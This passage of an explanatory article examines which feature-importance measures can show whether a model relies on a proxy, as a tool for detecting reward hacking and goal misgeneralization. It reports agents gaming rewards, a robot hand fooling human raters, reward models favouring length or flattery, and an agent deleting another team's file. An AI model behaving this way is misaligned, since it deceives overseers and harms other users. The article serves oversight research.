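# Which notion of feature importance matters for detecting reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

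## Reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and the question of what a decision rests on

Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are two ways in which an AI system can do well in training but still do something its designers did not want. Both belong mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. Feature importance is an older and more general subject that covers measures of how much an input matters to a prediction or to a model. It becomes relevant to both problems whenever two inputs are correlated in the training data, because a model can then use either one and behave the same way on that data. An overseer who wants to know which input the model uses will turn to a measure of importance, but there are many such measures, and they can rank two correlated features in opposite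 orders.

Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a function that takes the state of the environment and returns a probability for each available action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and training pushes the policy toward a high total. Designers can rarely write down their true objective in full, so they train on an imperfect stand-in, the *proxy reward*. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives a traffic example. Average speed seems a reasonable stand-in for good traffic flow, but self-driving cars that maximize it may block the on-ramps to keep other vehicles off the highway.

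### Reward hacking

The standard example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also awards points for hitting targets along the course, and researchers at OpenAI used the score as the reward. Their agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them again and again. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was still 20 percent above that of human players, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). *AI Finds A Way* also describes a similar case in the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare that an agent can't learn from a reward for winning alone, so researchers usually train on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed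 on the early levels and killed monsters there.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected total of the proxy can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this condition holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, so the condition is useless for training.

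Nearly any proxy reward can fail somewhere, so the useful question is where it still works. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as a reward function that correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy π₀ visits. Let J(π) be a policy's expected total proxy reward and J\*(π) its expected total true reward. A new policy π hacks the proxy reward, relative to π₀, when J(π) > J(π₀) but J\*(π) < J\*(π₀). The correlation held for the behaviour that π₀ produced, but optimization moved the policy to different states and actions.

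Current models vary widely in how often they game their tasks. In tests that the AI safety firm Gray Swan published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). One agent, assigned to free space in a shared build cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

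### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun experiment

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a model that receives correct feedback throughout training and then competently pursues a different goal in a new situation. An agent that gets stuck when researchers flip its camera image has lost a skill, which is a different failure from that of an agent that still navigates well but goes to the wrong place. The second agent has kept its skills but does not pursue the intended goal. In this literature, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal predicts its behaviour, whether or not anyone finds a representation of the goal inside the network.

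The experiment usually cited comes from Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (They first used the term "objective robustness failures" and adopted "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues in a later version.) CoinRun is a platform game with program-generated levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward for reaching a coin. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then put it into newly generated levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the agent could reach.

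The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. It sometimes bumped into the coin on the way but often missed it. Koch and colleagues also trained a series of agents on levels in which the coin was placed randomly 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often the agent ran past it in the test.

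Koch and colleagues then looked at what the parts of the agent responded to. Besides its policy, the agent had a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Next they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall. "Move right" therefore describes what the policy had learned better than "get to the end of the level" does. An attribution map, which marks the pixels to which the critic's estimate is most sensitive, was less conclusive. It highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, but Koch and colleagues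 concede that, judging from such maps alone, the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

They would have learned even less from a success rate alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only 3.63 percentage points more than a blind baseline that always moved right and sometimes jumped (55.50%). That difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and when the researchers watched it play, they saw it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Two of the five researchers, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, a company that was promoting its own remedy, but the baseline comparison doesn't depend on whether the remedy works. The opposite mistake is to blame an agent's goal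 for a failure caused by lack of skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) guards against this by also scoring agents on how well they achieve the unintended goal.

Koch and colleagues list three conditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough for the agent's skills to carry over, another objective has to track the true reward closely during training, and the two have to diverge afterwards. Almost any realistic task meets the first two conditions. What the agent then learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the tendency of its architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others. Predicting the outcome from an agent's training history is an active research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies this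 problem in small mazes.

### How the two failures differ

Koch and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by whether the agent scores well on its training reward while it is failing. The boat in the lagoon does, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly once the coin has moved. Someone who watches only the reward will therefore notice the CoinRun failure as soon as the levels change, but will never notice the boat's.

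Some writers use these terms more loosely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near-synonyms for reward hacking. The distinction matters because the two problems need different repairs. A designer fixes the boat by changing the reward, and fixes the CoinRun agent by moving the coin around in training. Behaviour alone may not show which repair a case needs. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, an agent heads straight into a pit. When the reward for the pit is +20, this is the best available policy, so the fault lies in the reward. When the reward is +5, a better policy exists, and the agent ends up in the pit only because it has not learned well enough. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, and the exercise's designers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

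The definitions also leave open how bad the result has to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that a proxy reward can be formally hackable even when the policy that training produces does no harm, and that the formal account of goal misgeneralization doesn't specify what counts as a low reward.

### Two meanings of "proxy", and two places to look

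The literature uses "proxy" both for a function, the proxy reward, such as the score in CoastRunners, and for a feature of the situation, such as the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Here, the *intended cue* is the feature that the designers want the decision to depend on, which in CoinRun is the coin. *Proxy* alone means a feature that correlates with the intended cue in the training data but may not elsewhere.

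The two meanings of "proxy" connect most visibly when the reward is itself learned. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using a reward learned from human judgements of short video clips. The people saw the scene from a single camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The intended cue was an object in the grip, but the judgements followed a proxy cue, a hand covering the object on the screen, so the reward learned from them was a bad proxy reward.

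Language models go through a similar process on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers and say which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score r so that the scores account for the choices. The usual assumption is that

Pr(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

so that equal scores mean a coin flip and a large gap means near certainty. The language model is the policy. Training adjusts it to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Wang and colleagues name some surface features that can raise the score without making an answer better, among them length, an authoritative tone, neat formatting and agreement with the user.

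The reward model's score or the policy's choice can therefore depend on a proxy, and finding this dependence in one is weak evidence of it in the other. If the reward model gives extra points for length, a policy that learns to write long answers is doing what training rewarded, so an audit should examine the reward model. In CoinRun, the game rewarded only the coin, so an audit of the reward would have found no fault, and only the trained agent depended on the level's layout. A reward model may also favor length in a way that the current policy does not yet exploit, and a test of that policy's answers will miss this.

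### Seeing a value and setting it

Two features are correlated when learning the value of one changes what to expect of the other. In the CoinRun training levels the correlation was perfect, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Watching the agent on those levels could not have shown which of the two it followed. The researchers answered the question by choosing the coin's position without regard to where the level ended.

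Seeing and setting give different answers outside machine learning as well. Someone who sees a barometer fall should expect rain, and someone who pushes the needle down by hand should not. The first observation carries along everything that normally goes with a falling barometer, while the push changes the needle and leaves the weather alone. With a trained model, setting a value can be very easy, since the overseer controls the input and can change one number and run the model again. (With a sentence or a picture it is harder to change one thing only.)

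Suppose the intended cue C and the proxy P are each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 and agree 95% of the time, which gives them a correlation coefficient of 0.9. The correct label is always C. For a reward model, C could stand for "the answer is correct" and P for "the answer is long". Five models take C and P as input. The first outputs C, the second outputs P, the third outputs their average, the fourth outputs "C or P" (1 if at least one of them is 1), and the fifth outputs "C and P" (1 only if both are).

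| C | P | Share of inputs | Correct label | Output C | Output P | Average | C or P | C and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The model that outputs C is always right. The model that outputs P is right 95% of the time without using the cue, because P matches C on 95% of inputs. "C or P" and "C and P" are each right 97.5% of the time. All five models are indistinguishable on inputs where C and P agree. A test set of twenty randomly drawn inputs has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of containing only such inputs.

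The model that outputs C makes no use of P, but it outputs 1 on 95% of inputs with P = 1 and on only 5% of inputs with P = 0. Someone who judges importance by that gap of 90 percentage points will conclude that P matters a great deal. The gap is 100 points for the model that outputs P, so this measure barely distinguishes the two models. If the overseer instead overwrites P with 1, and then with 0, while C varies as it always did, the model that outputs C produces a 1 half the time in both cases. Its gap is then zero, while the gap for the model that outputs P is still 100 points.

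A model can therefore be highly accurate while depending entirely on the proxy, and its output can be strongly associated with the proxy without depending on it at all. For any particular model, whether it scores answers or steers an agent, an overseer needs to know whether the output would change, and by how much, if the proxy changed and the intended cue stayed the same.

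## Importance as predictive value

Most measures of feature importance come from statistics, where people often train a model to learn something about the world. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has several biomarkers and a disease outcome for each patient. The doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with the disease, or whether one of them is still worth measuring when the others are available. Both questions are about a feature's predictive value, which is how much it improves the best achievable prediction of the target. An overseer instead wants to know what one particular model does with a feature.

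### Stand-alone and conditional importance

Let X₁, …, Xₚ be the features and Y the target. A *loss* is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Let Best(S) be the lowest average loss that any rule can achieve using only the features in the set S. A rule that uses no features has to make the same prediction every time.

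Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define two kinds of importance from these quantities:

stand-alone importance of Xⱼ = Best(nothing) − Best(Xⱼ)

conditional importance of Xⱼ = Best(everything except Xⱼ) − Best(everything)

The first is the gain from using Xⱼ alone, which the literature usually calls marginal importance. The second is the gain from adding Xⱼ when all the other features are already known. Both formulas describe the data and contain no trained model, so their values don't depend on which model is trained on that data.

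In the earlier example, the intended cue C and the proxy P agree on 95% of inputs, and C is the correct label. A constant guess is wrong half the time. The best rule that uses only P outputs P and is wrong 5% of the time, so the stand-alone importance of P is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. The stand-alone importance of C is only slightly higher, at 0.5. But a rule that uses C is never wrong, so adding P can't improve it, and the conditional importance of P is 0. The conditional importance of C is 0.05, because adding C to a rule that uses P removes the remaining 5% error.

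Correlation between features raises stand-alone importance and lowers conditional importance. When features matter only in combination, conditional importance is the higher of the two. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) illustrates this with the exclusive-or function, where the features are two independent fair coins and the target is 1 when the coins differ. Knowing one coin leaves the target at fifty-fifty, so each coin's stand-alone importance is zero. The two coins together determine the target, so each has a conditional importance of 0.5.

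Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example with both effects at once. Let Z, W and U be independent standard normal variables, let Y = ZW plus noise, and let Q = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²)·U, so that Q is a proxy for Z with correlation ρ. Under squared-error loss all three observed features Z, W and Q have a stand-alone importance of zero, because someone who knows only Z doesn't know the sign of W and can do no better than predict zero. The conditional importances are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. With ρ = 0.9, Z scores 0.19 and W scores 1, although the target depends on the two in exactly the same way. So a good proxy can make the intended cue look minor while scoring nothing itself. (Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all subsets of the others, give Q some of the credit.)

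### Refitting without the feature

Nobody knows Best(S) for real data, so analysts estimate it with trained models. The direct way is *leave-one-covariate-out* importance, or LOCO. The analyst trains a model f on all the features, runs the same training procedure again without Xⱼ to get a second model f₋ⱼ, and compares their errors on fresh data:

LOCOⱼ = Err(f₋ⱼ) − Err(f)

where Err is the average loss of that particular model. This describes a learning procedure, since it compares two of the procedure's products. If both models come close to the best possible predictor, LOCO comes close to conditional importance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen accordingly separate the value in the population, the value that the fitted models would show with unlimited test data, and the estimate from a finite test set. They call the gap between the first two "model error". A statistician wants that gap to be small.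 For an overseer it may be the interesting part, because one way for a model to fall short of the best predictor is to use the wrong feature.

In the example, the leave-one-out value of P in the population is 0, whatever model a developer has trained. A score computed from two actual models can differ from this value. Suppose the model trained on both features learns to output P, perhaps because P is easier to read, and the model trained without P learns to output C. The first model is wrong 5% of the time and the second is never wrong, so LOCO for P is 0 − 0.05 = −0.05. A negative score is a useful warning that training went better without P. But it is a poor measure of reliance, because any other flaw in the first model that the second lacked would also lower the score. The second model has also learned a new rule, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the first.

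### Permutation importance

To study one fixed model, the analyst leaves the model alone and spoils the feature. *Permutation importance* replaces Xⱼ with a substitute X̃ⱼ and measures how much the error grows:

permutation importance of Xⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over the data, and X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except Xⱼ. The name comes from the easiest way to produce substitutes, which is to shuffle one column of a data table. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two versions by where the substitute comes from:

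- With independent resampling, X̃ⱼ comes from the overall distribution of Xⱼ, without regard to the other features or the target. Shuffling the whole column does this.
- With conditional resampling, X̃ⱼ comes from the distribution of Xⱼ among cases that have the same values of all the other features, again without regard to the target.

Both scores are properties of a fixed model, although they also depend on the data the analyst runs it on. The table gives P's scores under 0-1 loss for three of the models introduced earlier. The LOCO row assumes that a model trained without P learns to output C.

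| Score of P | What it describes | Model outputs C | Model outputs P | Model outputs "C or P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone importance | The data | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Conditional importance | The data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | The learning procedure | 0 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Permutation, independent resampling | One model | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Permutation, conditional resampling | One model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

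For the model that outputs P, independent resampling makes the answers random. The error rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so the importance of P is 0.45. Conditional resampling draws a new P that again agrees with C 95% of the time. The model is still wrong on 5% of inputs, so the importance of P is zero even though the model uses only P.

Independent resampling does not measure a feature's stand-alone (or "marginal") importance, although many papers call the method "marginal". In the first model column, P has a stand-alone importance of 0.45 but a permutation score of 0 because the model ignores it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives counterexamples in both directions, including features that are independent of the target but get a nonzero score because they are informative in combination with other features.

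Conditional permutation and LOCO, by contrast, are closely related. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) reports that the two produce similar scores, and *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) treats them as estimates of the same quantity. The scores can still differ in size. For the model that outputs C, conditional resampling of C gives a score of 0.095, while the conditional importance of C is 0.05. They differ because conditional importance uses the best prediction possible from P without C, whereas resampling gives the original model a random draw of C. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for squared-error loss and a perfect predictor, the conditional permutation score is exactly twice the variance that remains in the output once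 the other features are known. For C that variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and doubling it gives 0.095. The close relation between the two methods depends on the model predicting about as well as possible, which a model that has learned a proxy may not do.

### Why conditional permutation misses reliance on a proxy

The zero for the model that outputs P is not an accident of the numbers. It follows from a general result that König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) prove in *Relative Feature Importance*. Let R be all the inputs other than P. Suppose that the target Y is independent of P given R, which means that anyone who knows R learns nothing more about Y from P. Let P̃ be the conditional substitute. Then:

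1. Pr(P̃, Y, R) = Pr(P̃ | R) × Pr(Y, R), because the analyst draws P̃ by looking only at R.
2. Pr(P̃ | R) has the same form as Pr(P | R), because that is the distribution the analyst draws from.
3. Pr(P | R) = Pr(P | Y, R), because Y and P are independent given R.
4. So the triple (P̃, Y, R) has the distribution Pr(P | Y, R) × Pr(Y, R), which is the distribution of the original triple (P, Y, R).

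The loss L(Y, f(P, R)) depends only on this triple, so its average is the same before and after resampling, and the difference is zero. This holds for every loss function and every model f, whether f ignores P, gives it a little weight or outputs only P.

The independence assumption holds for a typical proxy. If the intended cue determines the correct answer, and the other inputs include the cue or are enough to infer it, then P adds no information about the answer. The assumption can fail when the target is a human rating. If raters prefer long answers, length helps predict their ratings even when correctness is known, so the conditional score of length can be positive. If the target is correctness instead, the score returns to zero.

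König and colleagues also prove that a feature the model ignores scores zero under either kind of resampling. Together, the two results imply that a feature with a positive conditional score carries information about the target that the other features don't, and that the model uses the feature. A score of zero is harder to interpret. It follows whenever either condition fails, but it can also occur when both hold, for example because the loss function isn't sensitive to the kind of information the feature carries. A proxy adds no information about the target beyond what the other features carry, so its conditional score is zero whether or not the model uses it.

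Comparing errors under conditional resampling hides the reliance of the model that outputs P. Given C, the old and new values of P each disagree with C with probability 0.05, independently of each other, so they differ, and the output flips, with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Half of these flips correct a wrong answer and the other half make a right answer wrong, so the error rate doesn't change. An analyst can detect the reliance by measuring changes in the output instead of changes in the error. Borgonovo and colleagues give formulas for such a measure, half the average squared change in output, under both kinds of resampling. With independent resampling, it is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature.

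With conditional resampling, even the change in output shrinks as the correlation grows. If C and P agree with probability a, the output of the P model flips with probability 2a(1 − a). That is 0.095 at 95% agreement, about 0.002 at 99.9% and zero at 100%, although the model is the same in all three cases. Independent resampling flips the output half the time in each case, but it can create unrealistic inputs that the model was never trained on. König and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but note that the wider range of inputs gives more insight into a model's mechanism, which they call "highly desirable" for purposes like safety.

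### The two kinds of permutation in a simulation

Borgonovo and colleagues compared the two versions on a target with a known formula, a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features have a coefficient of 1, and the others have coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first two features, both with a coefficient of 1, are either uncorrelated or correlated at 0.9. The team trained a linear model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network on 2,000 data points, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

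Without correlation, the two versions agree, and the first feature's true score is 0.1667. At a correlation of 0.9, its conditional score drops to 0.0332, below the 0.0438 of the feature whose coefficient is only 0.5. The first feature still has a coefficient of 1, so changing that feature moves the target as much as before. The estimates from conditional permutation followed this drop closely for the linear model and the neural network, and less steadily for the forest. With independent permutation, the scores stayed near their uncorrelated level for the linear model and the network, and rose for the forest.

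Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional value as correct and describe the independent scores as inflated. That is reasonable if importance means unique information. But the linear model explained about 99% of the variance, and its dependence on the first feature is very unlikely to have fallen by four fifths. The independent score was a more accurate measure of the model's reliance on that feature. Because the target depends on the first feature, it is not a proxy, so conditional scores can also understate a model's use of the intended cue.

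A second comparison involves two models that use different features. In *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) trained a linear model and a random forest on the same simulated data. Three of the five features were strongly correlated with the other two and had next to no weight in the linear model. In the forest, independent permutation gave these three a clearly positive score, which disappeared under conditional resampling. A feature that a model ignores always scores zero under independent permutation, so the forest must have been using these three, and the method detected a real difference between the models. Blesch and colleagues instead describe the positive score as importance that "leaks" from the relevant features to their correlates.

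### Five ways for a feature to be irrelevant

Raskutti and colleagues sort out disagreements of this kind by asking what a score of zero should mean. A *null importance*, in their terms, states precisely when a feature is irrelevant, just as a null hypothesis states when an effect is absent. They define several null importances and don't rank them. The last two columns of the table apply each one to P, assuming that changing P does not change the correct answer (padding a wrong answer doesn't make it right).

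| Kind of null | The feature is irrelevant if | P, when the model outputs C | P, when the model outputs P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The model's output never depends on it | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Marginal | The target is independent of it | Relevant | Relevant |
| Conditional | The target is independent of it, given all the other features | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best model of a given class does as well without it | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
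| Causal | Setting it to another value leaves the target's distribution unchanged | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Only the functional row distinguishes the two models. The other four describe the target and its relation to the features, so they can't be used to identify which model is running, no matter how much data is available.

A functional null can be global or local. A model may be insensitive to P near one input and sensitive to it elsewhere, so a flat response at a few inputs doesn't rule out reliance on P. The global version is stricter because it covers every combination of values, including combinations that never occur in the data. Raskutti and colleagues show why this matters with two identical features, X₂ = X₁, and a model that outputs their average. Each feature is conditionally irrelevant, since the other already determines the target. Yet the model outputs 0 for the input (0,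 0) and 1 for the input (2, 0), so it uses the first feature.

They also simulated a noisy version of this case, in which three pairs of near-copies determine the target and twelve other features are pure noise. Permutation importance gave the six near-copies high scores. LOCO scored them about as low as the noise features, because a model that loses one member of a pair can use the other. An auditor with only the LOCO scores would have had no reason to suspect that the function used these six features.

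The risk-based null depends on the class of models. Let X₁ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let both X₂ and the target equal X₁². Then X₂ contains no information that X₁ lacks, but a linear model can't compute the square of X₁, so it predicts perfectly with X₂ and badly without it. Similarly, a proxy that is redundant in principle may still improve the predictions of a learner that has trouble extracting the intended cue, so the learner may learn to rely on it.

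### What conditional importance is good for

For scientific inference, conditional importance is often the right choice. Ewald and colleagues show that a nonzero conditional permutation score implies that the feature is informative about the target given all the others, however well the model performs. A nonzero score from independent permutation does not imply this. In one of their simulations, a linear model learned the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, where x₂ was a near-copy of x₁ and neither was related to the target. The two parts nearly cancel on unshuffled data, but shuffling either feature stops them from cancelling and raises the error, so both features look important. A scientist who reports them as informative about the target has made a false discovery. For an auditor, the same score is a correct finding, since the model does use both features and will make mistakes if their values ever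 stop being nearly equal.

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) explains where these false discoveries come from in the linear case. When a feature has no effect of its own but is correlated with features that do, its independent permutation score approaches a value proportional to its weight in the fitted model as the test set grows. This value is generally not zero. The weight is an error in the model, and conditional permutation is designed to ignore it. In the paper's simulations, conditional permutation kept the false positive rate at the intended 5% at every level of correlation, while ordinary permutation exceeded 5% as correlation rose. But an overseer is looking for weight on features that have no effect of their own, and conditional permutation removes that evidence.

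Conditional importance does help an overseer establish that a feature is only a proxy. A proxy typically has high stand-alone importance and zero conditional importance, because it predicts the target well but adds nothing once the other features are known. In the example, P has a stand-alone importance of 0.45 and a conditional importance of 0, while C has 0.5 and 0.05. An overseer who did not know which of the two was the intended cue could tell from the conditional scores. To find out whether a given model uses P, the overseer still has to test the model by changing P.

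The difference between 0.05 and 0 comes entirely from the 5% of inputs on which C and P disagree, so the labels on those inputs must be correct. If C and P never disagree, the method can't distinguish them. Chamma and colleagues note that two very highly correlated features both get a conditional importance of zero, and they attribute this to the definition, so a better estimator won't help. In the ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin's position and the end of the level would both score zero. The designers knew which one was the proxy because they had chosen the intended goal.

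## Dividing a model's output among its inputs

Permutation importance gives each feature one score for a whole data set. An overseer may instead want to explain a single output, such as a surprisingly high reward for one answer, by dividing it among the inputs. The most common tool for this is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee popularized it in machine learning in 2017 with a method and software package called SHAP. When features are correlated, Shapley values depend heavily on what replaces a feature that the calculation leaves out, and researchers disagree about which replacement is right.

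### How the Shapley value works

Suppose the players join the team one at a time, and v(S) is what a group S can earn by itself. Each player gets credit for the rise in earnings at the moment of joining. That rise depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

The sum runs over all groups S that don't contain player i, and n is the number of players. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two players there are two orders, so each score is a plain average of two numbers.

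The Shapley value is the only rule that meets these four conditions: the scores add up to the team's total, players who contribute equally to every group get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games.

To apply the rule to a model f and one particular input x, the analyst treats the features as players. The earnings v(S) are the output to expect when only the features in S have their actual values. With all features present this is f(x), and with none it is the model's average output, so the scores divide up the difference between the two. But a model can't run on half an input. The analyst has to fill in the absent features and average over the possibilities, and there are two main ways to do so:

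- Observational scores use v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The absent features take the values that go together with the present ones in the data. (Much of the literature calls these scores conditional.)
- Interventional scores use v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The absent features come from their overall distribution, whatever values the present ones have. They keep their correlations with one another. (The literature also calls these scores marginal.)

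The two versions give the same result if the features are independent. They give different results for the cue C and the proxy P, which agree on 95% of inputs. The table shows the calculation for the input C = P = 1. The model that outputs C and the model that outputs P both return 1 for this input, and each has an average output of 0.5, so the difference to divide between C and P is 0.5.

| Model and version | v(nothing) | v(C) | v(P) | v(C and P) | Score of C | Score of P |
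|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs C, observational | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| Outputs P, observational | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| Outputs C, interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outputs P, interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, P gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. Adding P first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.95, because C is 1 on 95% of the inputs where P is 1. Adding P after C changes nothing. P's credit is the average of 0.45 and 0, which is 0.225. In the third row, P adds nothing in either order, because the calculation no longer uses P to predict C.

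The observational scores still rank the features correctly for each model, but only narrowly. If C and P agree with probability a, the model that outputs C has a score of 0.25 + (1 − a)/2 for C and a/2 − 0.25 for P. The gap is 1 − a, the share of inputs on which C and P disagree. At 99.9% agreement the gap is 0.001, which an estimate can easily miss. Practical tools only approximate Shapley values, since the number of groups of features doubles with each added feature. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's ranking of features with the exact ranking on 3,200 inputs from six small data sets and found that the two matched completely on only 113.

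### The causal argument for interventional scores

Lundberg and Lee defined their scores observationally. Conditional averages are hard to compute, however, so their software used unconditional ones as an approximation, and other researchers set out to improve on it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, objected that the supposed approximation had been the right quantity all along. Their argument runs as follows:

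1. The thing to explain is the model's output, and the causes of that output are the numbers that go into the model.
2. These numbers are distinct from the real features they describe. (An analyst can type in a higher age for a patient and run the model again, and the patient gets no older.)
3. To measure what some inputs do, the analyst should set them and leave the other inputs alone. The others then keep their usual joint distribution.
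4. Averaging the output over that distribution gives E[f(x_S, X_rest)], the interventional version. A conditional average would also shift the other inputs, and so mix their effects with the effect under study.

We can make this argument without knowing how the features influence one another in the world, because it concerns only how the model turns its inputs into an output.

Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observationally, v(nothing) is 1/2 and v(x₂) is x₂, since seeing x₂ reveals x₁. So x₂ adds x₂ − 1/2 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. Its score is the average of the two, x₂/2 − 1/4, which is either 1/4 or −1/4. The interventional score of x₂ is always zero. This is the case a = 1 of the example with C and P, where the observational scores of a used and an unused feature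 are both 0.25.

The rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing applies to v, as Janzing and colleagues explain, and not to the model f. Under the observational definition, v changes when x₂ joins even though f does not depend on x₂, so x₂ gets a nonzero score without breaking the rule.

In linear models, the size of the same effect depends on how correlated the features are. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) considers f = x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the features are standard normal with correlation α. The observational scores are 1 + α and 3 − α. With independent features they equal the model's weights, 1 and 3, but at a correlation of 0.9 they are 1.9 and 2.1. Someone reading these scores would conclude that the two features matter about equally, although changing x₂ moves the output three times as far as changing x₁ by the same amount.

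Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, some trained on smartphone movement data, in which the interventional scores came closer to the correct ones. These experiments add little to the argument, because the team defined the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional score for a linear model.

Rozenfeld (2024) raises a different causal objection in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*. For two features, the observational score is the average of two causal scores, one assuming that the first feature influences the second and the other assuming the reverse. The method thus treats a correlation as if it were a causal link running both ways. Rozenfeld concludes that observational scores are unsound whenever features are correlated, which follows if the scores are meant to describe causes. But many defenders of observational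 scores use them to describe information, and would reject the causal argument's first premise, that the model's input-output behaviour is what should be explained.

Software has mostly moved to the interventional approach. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used tools use this approach by default.

### True to the model or true to the data

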